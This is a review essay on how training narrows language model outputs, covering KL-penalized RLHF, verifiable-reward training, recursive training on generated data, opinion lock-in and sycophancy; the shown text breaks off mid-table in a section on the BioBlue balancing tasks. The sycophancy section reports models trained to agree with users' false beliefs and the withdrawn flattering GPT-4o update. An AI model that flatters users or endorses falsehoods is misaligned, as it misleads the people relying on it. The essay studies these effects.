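The KL penalty pulls the trained model back toward the reference model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* points out that maximizing reward without this penalty leads to collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with the penalty, every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. This is true only if collapse means losing answers entirely, since a user will almost never see an answer that comes up once in a million attempts.

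The penalty also pulls towards the reference model, which is not necessarily broad. If the reference model gives A only 10% of the time, the same 60% majority raises A to 20% when β is 0.5 and to 86% when β is 0.1. The two answers are equally likely at a β of about 0.18. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the general formula for this crossing point, which is the gap in reward divided by the gap in the logarithms of the reference probabilities. The model gives both answers often only when β is near this value, because a higher β favours the reference model's usual answer and a lower β favours the higher-scoring one. The paper also finds that measuring the KL divergence in either direction can produce a varied model or a collapsed one, depending mostly on β and the rewards, contrary to the common belief that reversing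 the direction protects variety.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, even though removing the penalty would reduce variety further. The penalty combines a term that rewards variety with a term that rewards staying close to the reference model, and a single coefficient, β, sets the weight of both. A developer who raises β to get more variety therefore also limits the improvements that the training was meant to produce.

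### Raters who prefer familiar text

The derivation takes the raters' majority preference as given, but raters' biases narrow the model's output further. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that people comparing equally correct answers tend to choose the one to which a base model assigns higher probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this typicality bias as a preference for familiar text over novel alternatives, and attributes mode collapse partly to its presence in the data.

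Even a slight bias toward likelier answers can greatly reduce variety. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, and raters choose the likelier one in 55% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the likelier answer by (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4. Its share rises from 60% to about 92%, although the raters don't think it is more correct. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because it would reproduce the bias more faithfully. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since familiar wording is often easier to read.

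### A loop within reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check each answer. Every correct solution normally earns the same reward, so by the formula above, two correct solutions should keep the relative probability they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

Language models can lose variety even when training rewards different answers equally. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, equally for writing "1" or "2". With ordinary KL-penalized training, all but one of the runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured at the start. When the rewards are equal, the best solution under the KL penalty keeps the two numbers in their original proportions. Unless the model hardly ever wrote 2 to begin with, that solution can't explain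 the result, so the route that training takes must matter too.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, identify two biases along this route. Selection bias arises because training can only reward solutions the model produces. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, a correct solution with a probability of 30% is almost certain to appear at least once, but one with a probability of 3% has only a 39% chance. Reinforcement bias means that likelier correct solutions gain more. If training triples the probability of both, the first gains 60 percentage points and the second gains 6. The ratio between them is still ten to one, however, so the loss of variety comes from the missed solutions, which makes this partly a case of sampling loss.

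A true loop appears in the analysis by Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They follow training that simply raises average reward in small steps. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities of two answers, and let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the amounts by which their rewards exceed the current average. Then

rate of change of ln(*p*₁/*p*₂) = *p*₁*a*₁ − *p*₂*a*₂

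Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20% of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.5 and each correct answer scores 0.5 above it. The right-hand side is 0.15 − 0.10, which is positive, so the first answer's lead over the second grows only because the model already gave it more often. Solving the equation for this example gives the following path.

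| Accuracy | Leading answer's share of correct answers | Effective number of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1.96 |
| 90% | 69% | 1.85 |
| 95% | 73% | 1.79 |
| 99% | 83% | 1.58 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 1.30 |

This is feedback narrowing. Sinha and colleagues call the collapse unavoidable, but in the example it becomes very slow once errors are rare, because a correct answer then scores barely above the average. They acknowledge that a KL penalty counteracts the collapse, but think developers have to tune it carefully.

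d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, looked for the effect with problems that have several distinct solutions, such as colouring a graph so that no neighbouring points match. Software checked each solution and identified which one it was, so a change of wording did not count as variety. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three methods in five subject areas, and variety among correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 cases. On programming problems, the model at first solved 73 of 128 in more than one way. After one of the training methods, that number fell to as few as 22.

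The same researchers tested seven larger models from various companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The models were almost always right, but they used the equivalent of fewer than 1.5 different solutions per problem, although some problems had as many as 355. Since the test covered only finished models, it doesn't show which part of their training caused this.

### Which stage of training loses variety

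Tracing the loss to a training stage requires copies of the model from every stage, which most companies don't release, but which are available for Olmo 3. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt. Two lines of the model, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF but trains the language model directly on comparisons made by people or models, without a separate reward model. The Think line was trained on the outputs of two other models to write out its reasoning, while the Instruct line was trained on a wider range of sources to answer directly. A third line, RL-Zero, had only reinforcement learning.

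The table shows changes in how much answers differed in meaning, as percentages of the base model's variety.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both of the longer lines, the largest loss of variety came before any training on preferences. That fits the correction of the 2022 post, so the RLHF formula explains only part of the narrowing in this family. DPO reduced variety most where there was still some to lose. Reinforcement learning on its own reduced variety only slightly, even though it had no KL penalty in this family, so the loop described by Sinha and colleagues need not get far in a real training run. But RL-Zero was also much less accurate. On a set of school mathematics problems, its versions got 49–61% right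 on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

The comparison did not isolate the effect of training data, because the Instruct line began from the Think line after its supervised stage. The Instruct line then regained some of the variety that stage had removed. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled every model's answers with less randomness than the base model's makers recommend, which probably understates how varied the base model is.

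On story prompts, the Think line's vocabulary became much more varied while its stories became more alike in meaning, so counting different words would have missed the loss of variety. By a measure that counts similar outputs as partly the same, 16 stories from the base model amounted to about seven different ones, and 16 from the trained models to fewer than three. An AI judge still preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

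Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. A model that gives eight different wrong answers is more varied than one that is always right, but worse. Karouzos and colleagues removed the mistakes by measuring variety among correct answers only. Less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, about 60% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. An overall figure for lost variety is therefore a poor measure of harm unless wrong answers are excluded.

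### What prompts and repeated sampling recover

If a model still contains the lost answers, a user might get them back without retraining. The obvious method is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. In the 2022 post's test on the question about bugs, a temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and 1.9 turned the text to nonsense before it produced a different answer. Slocum and colleagues found more variety at 1.4 in two-sentence stories about a doctor, but also strings of broken words and stray computer code.

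Asking a model the same question many times doesn't add much variety either. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 answers per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol. On programming problems with several hundred solutions, those answers included between one and four of them. Pooling answers from two models covered more solutions than using either alone, because different models concentrate on different answers.

Karouzos and colleagues also tried telling models in the Think line not to reason before answering, but variety hardly changed, and accuracy fell by up to 32 percentage points on some tasks. They conclude that the loss is in the model's weights and that changes at the time of use cannot fix it alone.

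That conclusion is too strong for prompts that change the question. In the 2022 post, text-davinci-002 produced a fairly even spread of random numbers when prompted to imitate a computer running a program. In verbalized sampling, which Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for typicality bias, the prompt requests several answers at once with a probability for each, as in "five jokes about coffee and their probabilities". Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

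Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions with many correct answers. When models could give up to 100 answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o covered 93% of the correct ones with the plain request and 78% with verbalized sampling. For the smaller Llama 8B, the figures were 92% and 89%. The test is weak evidence about jokes or stories, which have no complete list of good answers, but it shows that models can produce many answers that they rarely give when asked for one.

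### Models that are too varied

Whether a model has too little variety depends on what it is supposed to match. Skobelev and colleagues measure the chance that two of a model's answers to the same question match, and divide it by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's. If people split 60–40 on a question, two of them agree 52% of the time. A model that splits 98–2 gives the same answer twice 96% of the time, a ratio of about 1.8.

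Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models that had already been trained to follow instructions. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models repeated answers more often than people did, with typical ratios of model to human repetition between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the human programmers. Further supervised fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the typical ratio towards 1, whether it started above or below. The paper also proves that the gap between the model's chance of repetition and people's can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between their distributions of answers, so a model that fits the human data closely enough must be about as varied as people are.

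Fresh data can therefore restore breadth if it comes from the people whose variety the developer wants to match. But the ratio is a weak check on its own, because a model that splits 40–60 where people split 60–40 scores a perfect 1 despite reversing the majority. The result also concerns supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't contradict the formula for RLHF, in which the collapse persists even with more preference data.

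### Remedies and their measured costs

Several groups have tried changing the training. Soft Preference Learning, by Slocum and colleagues, splits the KL penalty into two terms so that variety has its own weight, α. If the reference model favors neither answer, the odds in the earlier example become 1.5 to the power 1/α, so α = 1 reproduces the raters' 60–40 split however weak the tie to the reference model is. In practice, answer quality fell before α reached 1, and a middle setting worked best. One reason may be that raters in the dataset disagreed 37% of the time, much of it probably through carelessness, so a model that reproduced their disagreement would also reproduce their mistakes.

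GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards. They set a threshold for a good answer and give every answer above it a bonus that exactly offsets its rarity in the reference model. At β = 0.1, an answer ten times rarer than the most common good one gets an extra 0.23 in reward. The best solution then gives all good answers equal probability. The method needs a sensible threshold because it treats all answers above it as equally good.

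Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often it currently appears, so a rare correct answer counts for more and an answer no longer gains just from being common. In a small artificial world with four equally good goals, standard training settled on one, while their method reached all four. Without a KL penalty, though, the method produces answers in proportion to their rewards. An answer half as good as the best would still appear half as often, which is a serious drawback where quality matters.

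Gai and colleagues reward unlikely solutions only when they are correct. A general bonus for variety, used in earlier work, also encouraged unusual wrong answers, which explains why it helped on an arithmetic game with many solutions per puzzle but hurt on mathematics problems with few. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution and keep training on all of them equally, so a solution stays in training even if the model doesn't generate it again.

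| Remedy | Measured benefit | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | More varied stories | Broken text at 1.4 |
| Soft Preference Learning | More variety than temperature for the same loss of quality | Quality falls as α rises |
| Bonus for rare good answers | 4.6 distinct answers to creative questions, against 3.9 with a standard method | Average training reward of 15.3, against 15.6 |
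| Rewarding unlikely correct solutions | Scores up to 6.7% higher in mathematics | No loss of accuracy found in models of up to 8 billion parameters |
| Replaying stored solutions | Higher accuracy and more variety at three model sizes | An extra training update for each problem |
| Reinforcement learning only | 93% of the base model's variety kept | About 30 to 45 points of accuracy in school mathematics |

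The figures come from different tasks, so the remedies can't be ranked precisely. Still, the two methods that act only on correct solutions have the best results, improving both accuracy and variety. Both methods need software that can recognize a correct answer. Nobody has such software for stories or political questions, so developers have to decide how much quality to give up for variety in those cases. The bonus for rare good answers did well on creative questions by one count of distinct answers, but a measure based on meaning showed no improvement.

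*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* makes a more speculative proposal, which is to change the update rule so that it supplies only a finite amount of reinforcement, which runs out once the agent's predictions have caught up with the reward. Every reward would then behave like food, rather than a drug, in Redish's model of addiction. The post's examples are very simple agents, and they don't show that the rule would work for a language model.

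### Narrow answers and narrow values

A model that always colours a graph the same way has narrow outputs, but it would be strange to say it values that colouring. Even on contested questions, repeated answers don't necessarily show narrow values. One reply to the 2022 post pointed out that a model that assigns a claim 80% probability should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in 80% of its answers. Likewise, a model could give everyone the same account of a political dispute and describe all the main positions fairly. Karouzos and colleagues found steep losses of variety on questions about values, 78% in one dataset for the Think line, but they say their measures can't show which viewpoints disappeared, if any did.

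Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, came closer to testing values. They trained three language models on everyday decisions whose two options expressed opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism, and always rewarded the same side. They did this for six values, with a separate copy of the model for each side. The models soon chose the trained side on almost every new question, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out. They also took that side more often in open-ended answers.

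The researchers then told each model to answer from the opposite point of view. At the start the models could easily do this for either side, but they did it less and less as training went on or as the tie to the starting model weakened. In most failures the model could no longer identify which option matched the view it had been told to take, and it rarely refused outright. When the researchers trained the models only to recognize which answer fitted which view, the models regained much of the lost ability, though their own choices mostly stayed on the trained side.

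Recovering the ability did not restore the old choices, so this is stronger evidence about values than a set of similar stories. The rats in Bordeaux left the cocaine lever once the other lever offered something good, but the model had both options every time and kept choosing the one training had favoured, even on new subjects. If a language model has values at all, a change in one of them would look roughly like this. But each model moved along a single scale, from one side of a disagreement to the other. A model that has become reliably individualist may care about honesty or kindness as much as before, and the experiment did not test whether the trained value had displaced any others.

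## Models trained on their own outputs, from 2023

Training on people's preferences narrows a language model's answers, but the narrowing becomes a loop only if the narrowed model shapes its successor. This can happen unplanned. People post AI-generated text and images online, developers collect them with other web data, and the next model learns partly from the last one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting decline model collapse.

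### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The simplest case uses only a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), with no neural network. A program draws *n* numbers from the curve, calculates their mean and variance, draws *n* new numbers from the bell curve with that mean and variance, and repeats. The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the mean of the curve they came from, so each fit tends to understate the spread. On average, the variance falls by the factor 1 − 1/*n* per round. After 100 rounds, about 37% of it is left with *n* = 100, and 99% with *n* = 10,000.

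Most runs narrow faster than this average, because a few runs that stay wide pull it up. With *n* = 100, a typical run keeps only about 13% of its variance after 100 rounds. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias and keeps the average variance constant, but a typical run still loses nearly two-thirds of its variance. Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse* that collapse is practically certain in such simple cases unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stay in use.

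This is sampling loss, which happens because a finite sample often misses the extremes of the curve, even though nothing in the procedure favours the middle. Rare words are lost in the same way. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text. If each round resamples a very large text, a word that appeared ten times has a 50% chance of vanishing within about 27 rounds, and a word that appeared 1,000 times has the same chance of vanishing within about 2,900.

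Sampling loss and feedback narrowing also differ in which option survives. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that a language model retrained only on its own output ends up with a single output, and that each output's chance of surviving equals its original probability. From a 55/45 split, the less common option would therefore survive in 45% of runs, whereas in the two-option model of feedback it never survives. Researchers can tell the two processes apart by repeating an experiment many times, but not from a single run.

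Xie and Hu list two further sources of error. The model may be unable to represent the data, just as a single bell curve cannot represent data with two peaks, or training may find a poor fit. These errors carry over from each round to the next.

Image generators can drift even without such errors. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step, and for numerical reasons it normally stops slightly early, leaving a trace of noise. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves that these traces build up over rounds of retraining even if the model learns perfectly. Fine structure disappears first, and separate clusters blur together. With almost no fresh data, the outputs approach pure noise, which is useless but not narrow, so model collapse does not always mean a loss of breadth.

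### Replacing the data or keeping it

In work first reported in 2023, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) found that image generators lost quality or variety unless each generation received enough fresh real data.

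The alarming results came mainly from experiments in which each generation's output replaced the earlier data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the damage was minor. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) objected that replacement is unrealistic because new material on the web is added to the old. When they kept all the earlier data, the error stopped growing.

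A simple estimation problem shows why. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that estimates an average from a series of noisy batches. The first batch is real. In later batches, some of the data are synthetic, centred on the learner's latest estimate, and the learner can't tell which. The table shows the expected squared error as a multiple of the error after the first batch. The first row is for a learner that discards old batches. The other rows use Amin and colleagues' formula for a learner that pools all batches equally.

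| Old data | Synthetic share of new batches | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 100% | 10 | 100 |
| Kept | 100% | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Kept | 90% | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| Kept | 50% | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Kept | 0% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Every round adds as much squared error as the first if its outputs replace the earlier training data. If the outputs are added to the earlier data instead, the tenth batch is a tenth of the pool and adds a hundredth as much. The total, as a multiple of the first round's error, is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

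In the second row, the error stays bounded, but the learner would have done better to train only on the first batch. Amin and colleagues prove that when the synthetic share of the data is high enough, giving the first batch extra weight works better than weighting all the data equally.

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) replied that mixing real and synthetic data may not be enough, because even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. For example, suppose 1% of the data come from a source whose average is wrong by one unit. A learner's estimate of the average will be off by 0.01 units however much data it collects. If individual data points vary by about one unit, this error exceeds the sampling error once there are more than 10,000 points.

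The two sides used different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error grows without limit over generations, and Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether it keeps falling as data increases. A model whose error settles at a small constant level has collapsed by the second definition but not the first. Shumailov and colleagues emphasized a third definition, the loss of rare content, which is the closest to a loss of breadth.

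The choice of measure also affects how fast collapse appears to be. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, cite earlier work that found variance falls too slowly to matter much, but they found that images lost variety quickly. They trained a diffusion model on 32,768 photographs and then repeatedly on its own output. Early versions produced new images, but after several more rounds the model could only copy images from its training set. The generated images had formed many tight clusters that together covered about the same range as before, so variance was a poor measure of the lost variety. Entropy, on which the effective number is based, fell steadily. Choosing training images to keep entropy high slowed the decline.

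### How much fresh data is enough

In Amin and colleagues' estimation problem, the long-run rate at which the error falls depends on whether more than half of each new batch is synthetic. Below half, the error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, as it does with real data alone, though after the first round it is always higher. Above half, it falls more slowly. With 90% synthetic data, halving the error eventually takes about 32 times as many rounds as the learner has already run, compared with twice as many for a learner with only real data.

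The results can be worse for classification. Suppose a learner must infer an exam's pass mark from a list of scores labeled "pass" or "fail", and earlier versions of the learner supplied more than half of the labels. Amin and colleagues prove that repeatedly choosing the pass mark that best fits all the data can leave the learner stuck on a wrong answer. They also describe methods that find the right answer whatever share of the labels is synthetic, though they don't account for how much computing those methods would take.

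*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) calculates how quickly fresh data remove old errors. If a fraction *f* of each round's data is fresh, an error from *m* rounds ago is multiplied by (1 − *f*)^(2*m*). After ten rounds, 12% of it is left when *f* is 10%, and about a millionth when *f* is 50%. If every round adds the same error, the total levels off at about 5.3 times a single round's error with 10% fresh data and 1.3 times with 50%. The result holds only when each round's error is small, and up to constant factors. In a simulation of 20 rounds, the outputs scattered widely with 10% fresh data, deteriorated moderately with 50% and stayed stable with 90%.

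How much fresh data is enough depends on the task, the model and how much error is acceptable. Even a small amount can help, as with the outside influence *a* in the two-option model.

*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes a simple remedy of keeping some of the earlier human data and adding generated data to it. The old text can preserve the variety it already contains, but it can't supply anything people have thought of since.

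### Retraining on what people choose

People post only some of what a model produces, so their preferences can shape the data used to train later models. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, so a model trained on it learns from what users chose.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this leads. In each round the model produces *K* outputs, and a user picks output *x* with a probability proportional to e^(*r*(*x*)), where *r* measures how much she likes it. The next model learns only from the chosen outputs. When *K* is large, the update is

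new share of *x* = old share of *x* × e^(*r*(*x*)) / (average of e^*r* over all outputs)

Suppose there are two kinds of image, A and B, and users prefer A in 60% of direct comparisons. With a large *K*, each round multiplies the odds of A by 60/40 = 1.5. From an even start, A's share is 60% after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. Ferbach and colleagues show that *t* rounds of this retraining have the same result as one round of RLHF with β = 1/*t*, which is why the last two figures match those calculated earlier for preference training at β = 0.2 and β = 0.1. The retraining has this effect even if nobody builds a reward model or intends to optimize anything.

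With only two images to choose from, the process is slower. If A's share is *p*, both images are of kind A with probability *p*², and with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) there is one of each and the user picks A 60% of the time. Adding these up gives

new *p* = *p* + 0.2 *p*(1 − *p*)

The table shows what happens from an even start when part of each round's training data is fresh, with equal numbers of A and B in that part.

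| Fresh share of training data | A after 10 rounds | A in the long run | Effective number in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 75% | 79% | 1.66 |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 1.99 |

Ferbach and colleagues prove the general version. Without fresh data, the average reward rises every round until only the outputs with the highest reward are left. These keep their original proportions relative to each other, so some variety can survive if people like several things exactly equally. With fresh data, the average reward still ends up higher than at the start, but the model is certain to stay within a fixed distance of the real data if the curated share is below 1/*K*, which is a quarter for an interface that offers four images. This limit may be stricter than necessary, since the mixture in the example still settles when the curated share is 90%.

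The theory was tested on a generator of small pictures in ten categories, with a formula in place of users. When the formula favoured aeroplanes, they dominated the output within ten rounds. When it favoured whatever an image classifier recognized most confidently, the categories also became uneven, although the formula did not refer to any category. When two-thirds of the training images were real, the proportions stayed roughly equal.

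Fresh real data protects a model less well when people choose images to mislead it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data did not counteract the effect of those choices.

Users like A just as much in the tenth round as in the first. The model narrows because each round applies the same preference to a model that earlier rounds have already narrowed. This is repeated peak selection, whereas preference amplification would also require the users' tastes to change.

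### When tastes follow the model

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) added the effect of a model's output on users' tastes, which move a little towards the average output in every round. If the model retrains only on what users choose, any option with a large enough initial lead in both the model's output and users' tastes takes over, so the result depends on the starting point. With enough fresh data, the output and tastes settle at one mixture of options wherever they start.

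That guarantee holds only under very strict conditions. The paper's formula requires the synthetic share to be below a sixth, and lower still if users choose consistently. If they choose as consistently as in the paper's main experiments, the limit is about one part in ten billion. The experiments stayed stable with 10% synthetic data, so training can remain stable with much less fresh data than the proof requires.

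Those experiments again used pictures in ten categories and a formula in place of users. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats became dominant when the users initially preferred cats. With 90% real images, the categories stayed roughly equal in both cases.

Changes in the simulated users' tastes probably contributed little to this takeover, although it looks like runaway preference amplification. The users started with the strongest possible taste for one category, so that taste could not grow, and their tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. Fixed tastes produced much the same takeover in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment.

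The content of the fresh data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four categories, which they treated as expensive to collect, to keep at least 8% of the output. Fresh data split equally among all categories failed to achieve this when it made up half of the training data. Fresh data weighted towards the four categories succeeded when it made up a third. The weighted data cost about 7% more than the equal mix that failed, but a third less than an equal mix large enough to work.

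### The lock-in hypothesis

People can pass a model's influence on to one another even if nobody retrains the model. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes this social loop from the technical one but notes that the two are connected, because the phrases and ideas people keep using become future training data. If people have absorbed a model's views, their new writing is no longer fully fresh data.

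In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop could fix a whole population on a false belief. In their mathematical model, one AI and many users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, every user makes new, unbiased measurements. The AI learns from the users' opinions and gives everyone a combined estimate. Each user treats that estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she told the AI earlier. She therefore counts her own opinion twice, and the AI then learns from her increased confidence.

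Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each user's opinion and λ₂ each user's trust in the AI, where 1 means taking a stated opinion at full weight. On each trip from the users to the AI and back, the weight of old opinions changes by the factor

(number of users) × λ₁ × λ₂

Everyone converges on the truth if the factor is below 1, but they all become certain of a wrong answer if it is above 1. With a factor of 1.1, old opinions carry almost 14,000 times their original weight after 100 trips, and new measurements can't outweigh them. With 100 users, trust above 0.1 in both directions is enough to push the factor above 1. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust each opinion less as the group grows, which would weaken the effect.

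The argument that nothing corrects an AI's values depends on the premise that reality does correct false beliefs. In this model, accurate measurements keep arriving, but they have less and less influence because everyone is too confident. This happens only if nobody realizes that the AI is repeating the users' own opinions. A user who discounted the repetition would keep learning.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played users and another copy played a trusted authority. They debated four topics from a Reddit forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority summarized everyone's views, and the users revised theirs. In runs of up to 200 rounds, opinions on every topic gathered near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people, because the participants were all the same model, were told how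 far to trust the authority, and received no new evidence.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence of the loop in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 real conversations between 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in people's messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They expected the loop, if it exists, to reduce this variety over time, and to reduce it faster after each switch to a version trained on newer human data.

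On the value-laden topics, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three testable version changes. In an analysis of the most active 1% of users that controlled for who was writing, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

Even a clear drop would not show that the loop caused it. A new version may be better at some tasks or more reluctant to discuss politics, and either could change what people type without affecting what they believe. No comparison group kept the old version, and no one outside OpenAI knows how much each version had learned from people influenced by earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest randomized experiments, which a company with its own chatbot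 could run most easily.

Laboratory experiments give better evidence for parts of the loop. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) asked people whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad on average. People chose "sad" about 53% of the time, and an AI system trained on their answers did so about 65% of the time. New participants chose "sad" about 50% of the time before seeing the AI's judgements and about 56% afterwards. Seeing other people's judgements had no such effect. The AI system amplified a small human bias and passed it on to new people, although the experiment tested quick visual judgements rather than values.

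### Sycophancy and the loss of disagreement

In the lock-in model, everyone ends up with the same opinion. A chatbot can also remove disagreement by telling each user that she is right, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. This would leave people as different from one another as before but more fixed in their views.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that preference training can make a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reference model agrees with her 20% of the time. If raters favour the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, the same slight preference they had for familiar text in the earlier example, training at β = 0.1 raises the rate of agreement to 65%. Training changes much less if the model was almost certain to correct her at the start.

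To see how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Whether preference training favours flattery therefore depends on what raters reward for each question.

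Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward when a model agrees with a false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They did not test this penalty. Applying it would require a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false, which is hardest on the moral and political questions where disagreement may matter most. At best, the penalty would return the model to its original level of sycophancy.

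In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the signal that limited sycophancy.

Experiments suggest that users often reward sycophancy. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic one became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. If developers train on ratings like these, the next model will agree with users even more readily.

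Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of chatbot agreement and disagreement in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short political conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them made their views less extreme and less certain. Disagreement from a chatbot can therefore counteract a drift toward extreme views, at least for the length of a conversation. But given a choice, people preferred the chatbot that agreed with them.

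## AI systems running without outside correction, from 2025

Since 2025, researchers have run limited experiments that remove some of the usual correction from AI systems. They let a model act alone for a hundred steps, talk to a copy of itself, or grade its own answers. Nobody has built an AI system that controls its surroundings well enough to escape all correction.

Most of these experiments leave the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) unchanged. They change only the context, the text the model reads before each reply, which includes its own earlier replies. Starting a new conversation clears the context and so undoes any change in the model's behavior. When a model trains on grades it gives itself, its weights change, so the effect lasts.

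### Balancing two quantities

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026; first released in 2025) tested models with no people in the loop but still gave them corrective feedback. Two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each did a set of simple balancing tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per task. At every step, the model read the current state, its latest rewards and the full history, then answered with one or two numbers.

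In one task, the model had to keep two levels near a target of 100. Both levels changed randomly at every step, and the model could only add to them. Each unit it added earned 1 point, but once a level was more than 10 away from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the gap. Both models managed this for a while, then drove one level far above its target. In the most extreme published run, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to one level at step 31, then 20, then 25, and by step 99 it was adding 325. That level was then 10,984 units too high, so the model earned 325 points for the step and lost 109,840. In the published steps of the same run, the model kept the other level within 10 units of its target.

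In another task, the model could divide 10 units per step between two running totals, A and B, which started at 110 and 120. Each unit added to a total earned less as that total grew, and the model lost points when the totals drifted apart. The table shows one run by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Step | Units given to A and B | Total A | Total B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 and 5 | 128 | 142 |
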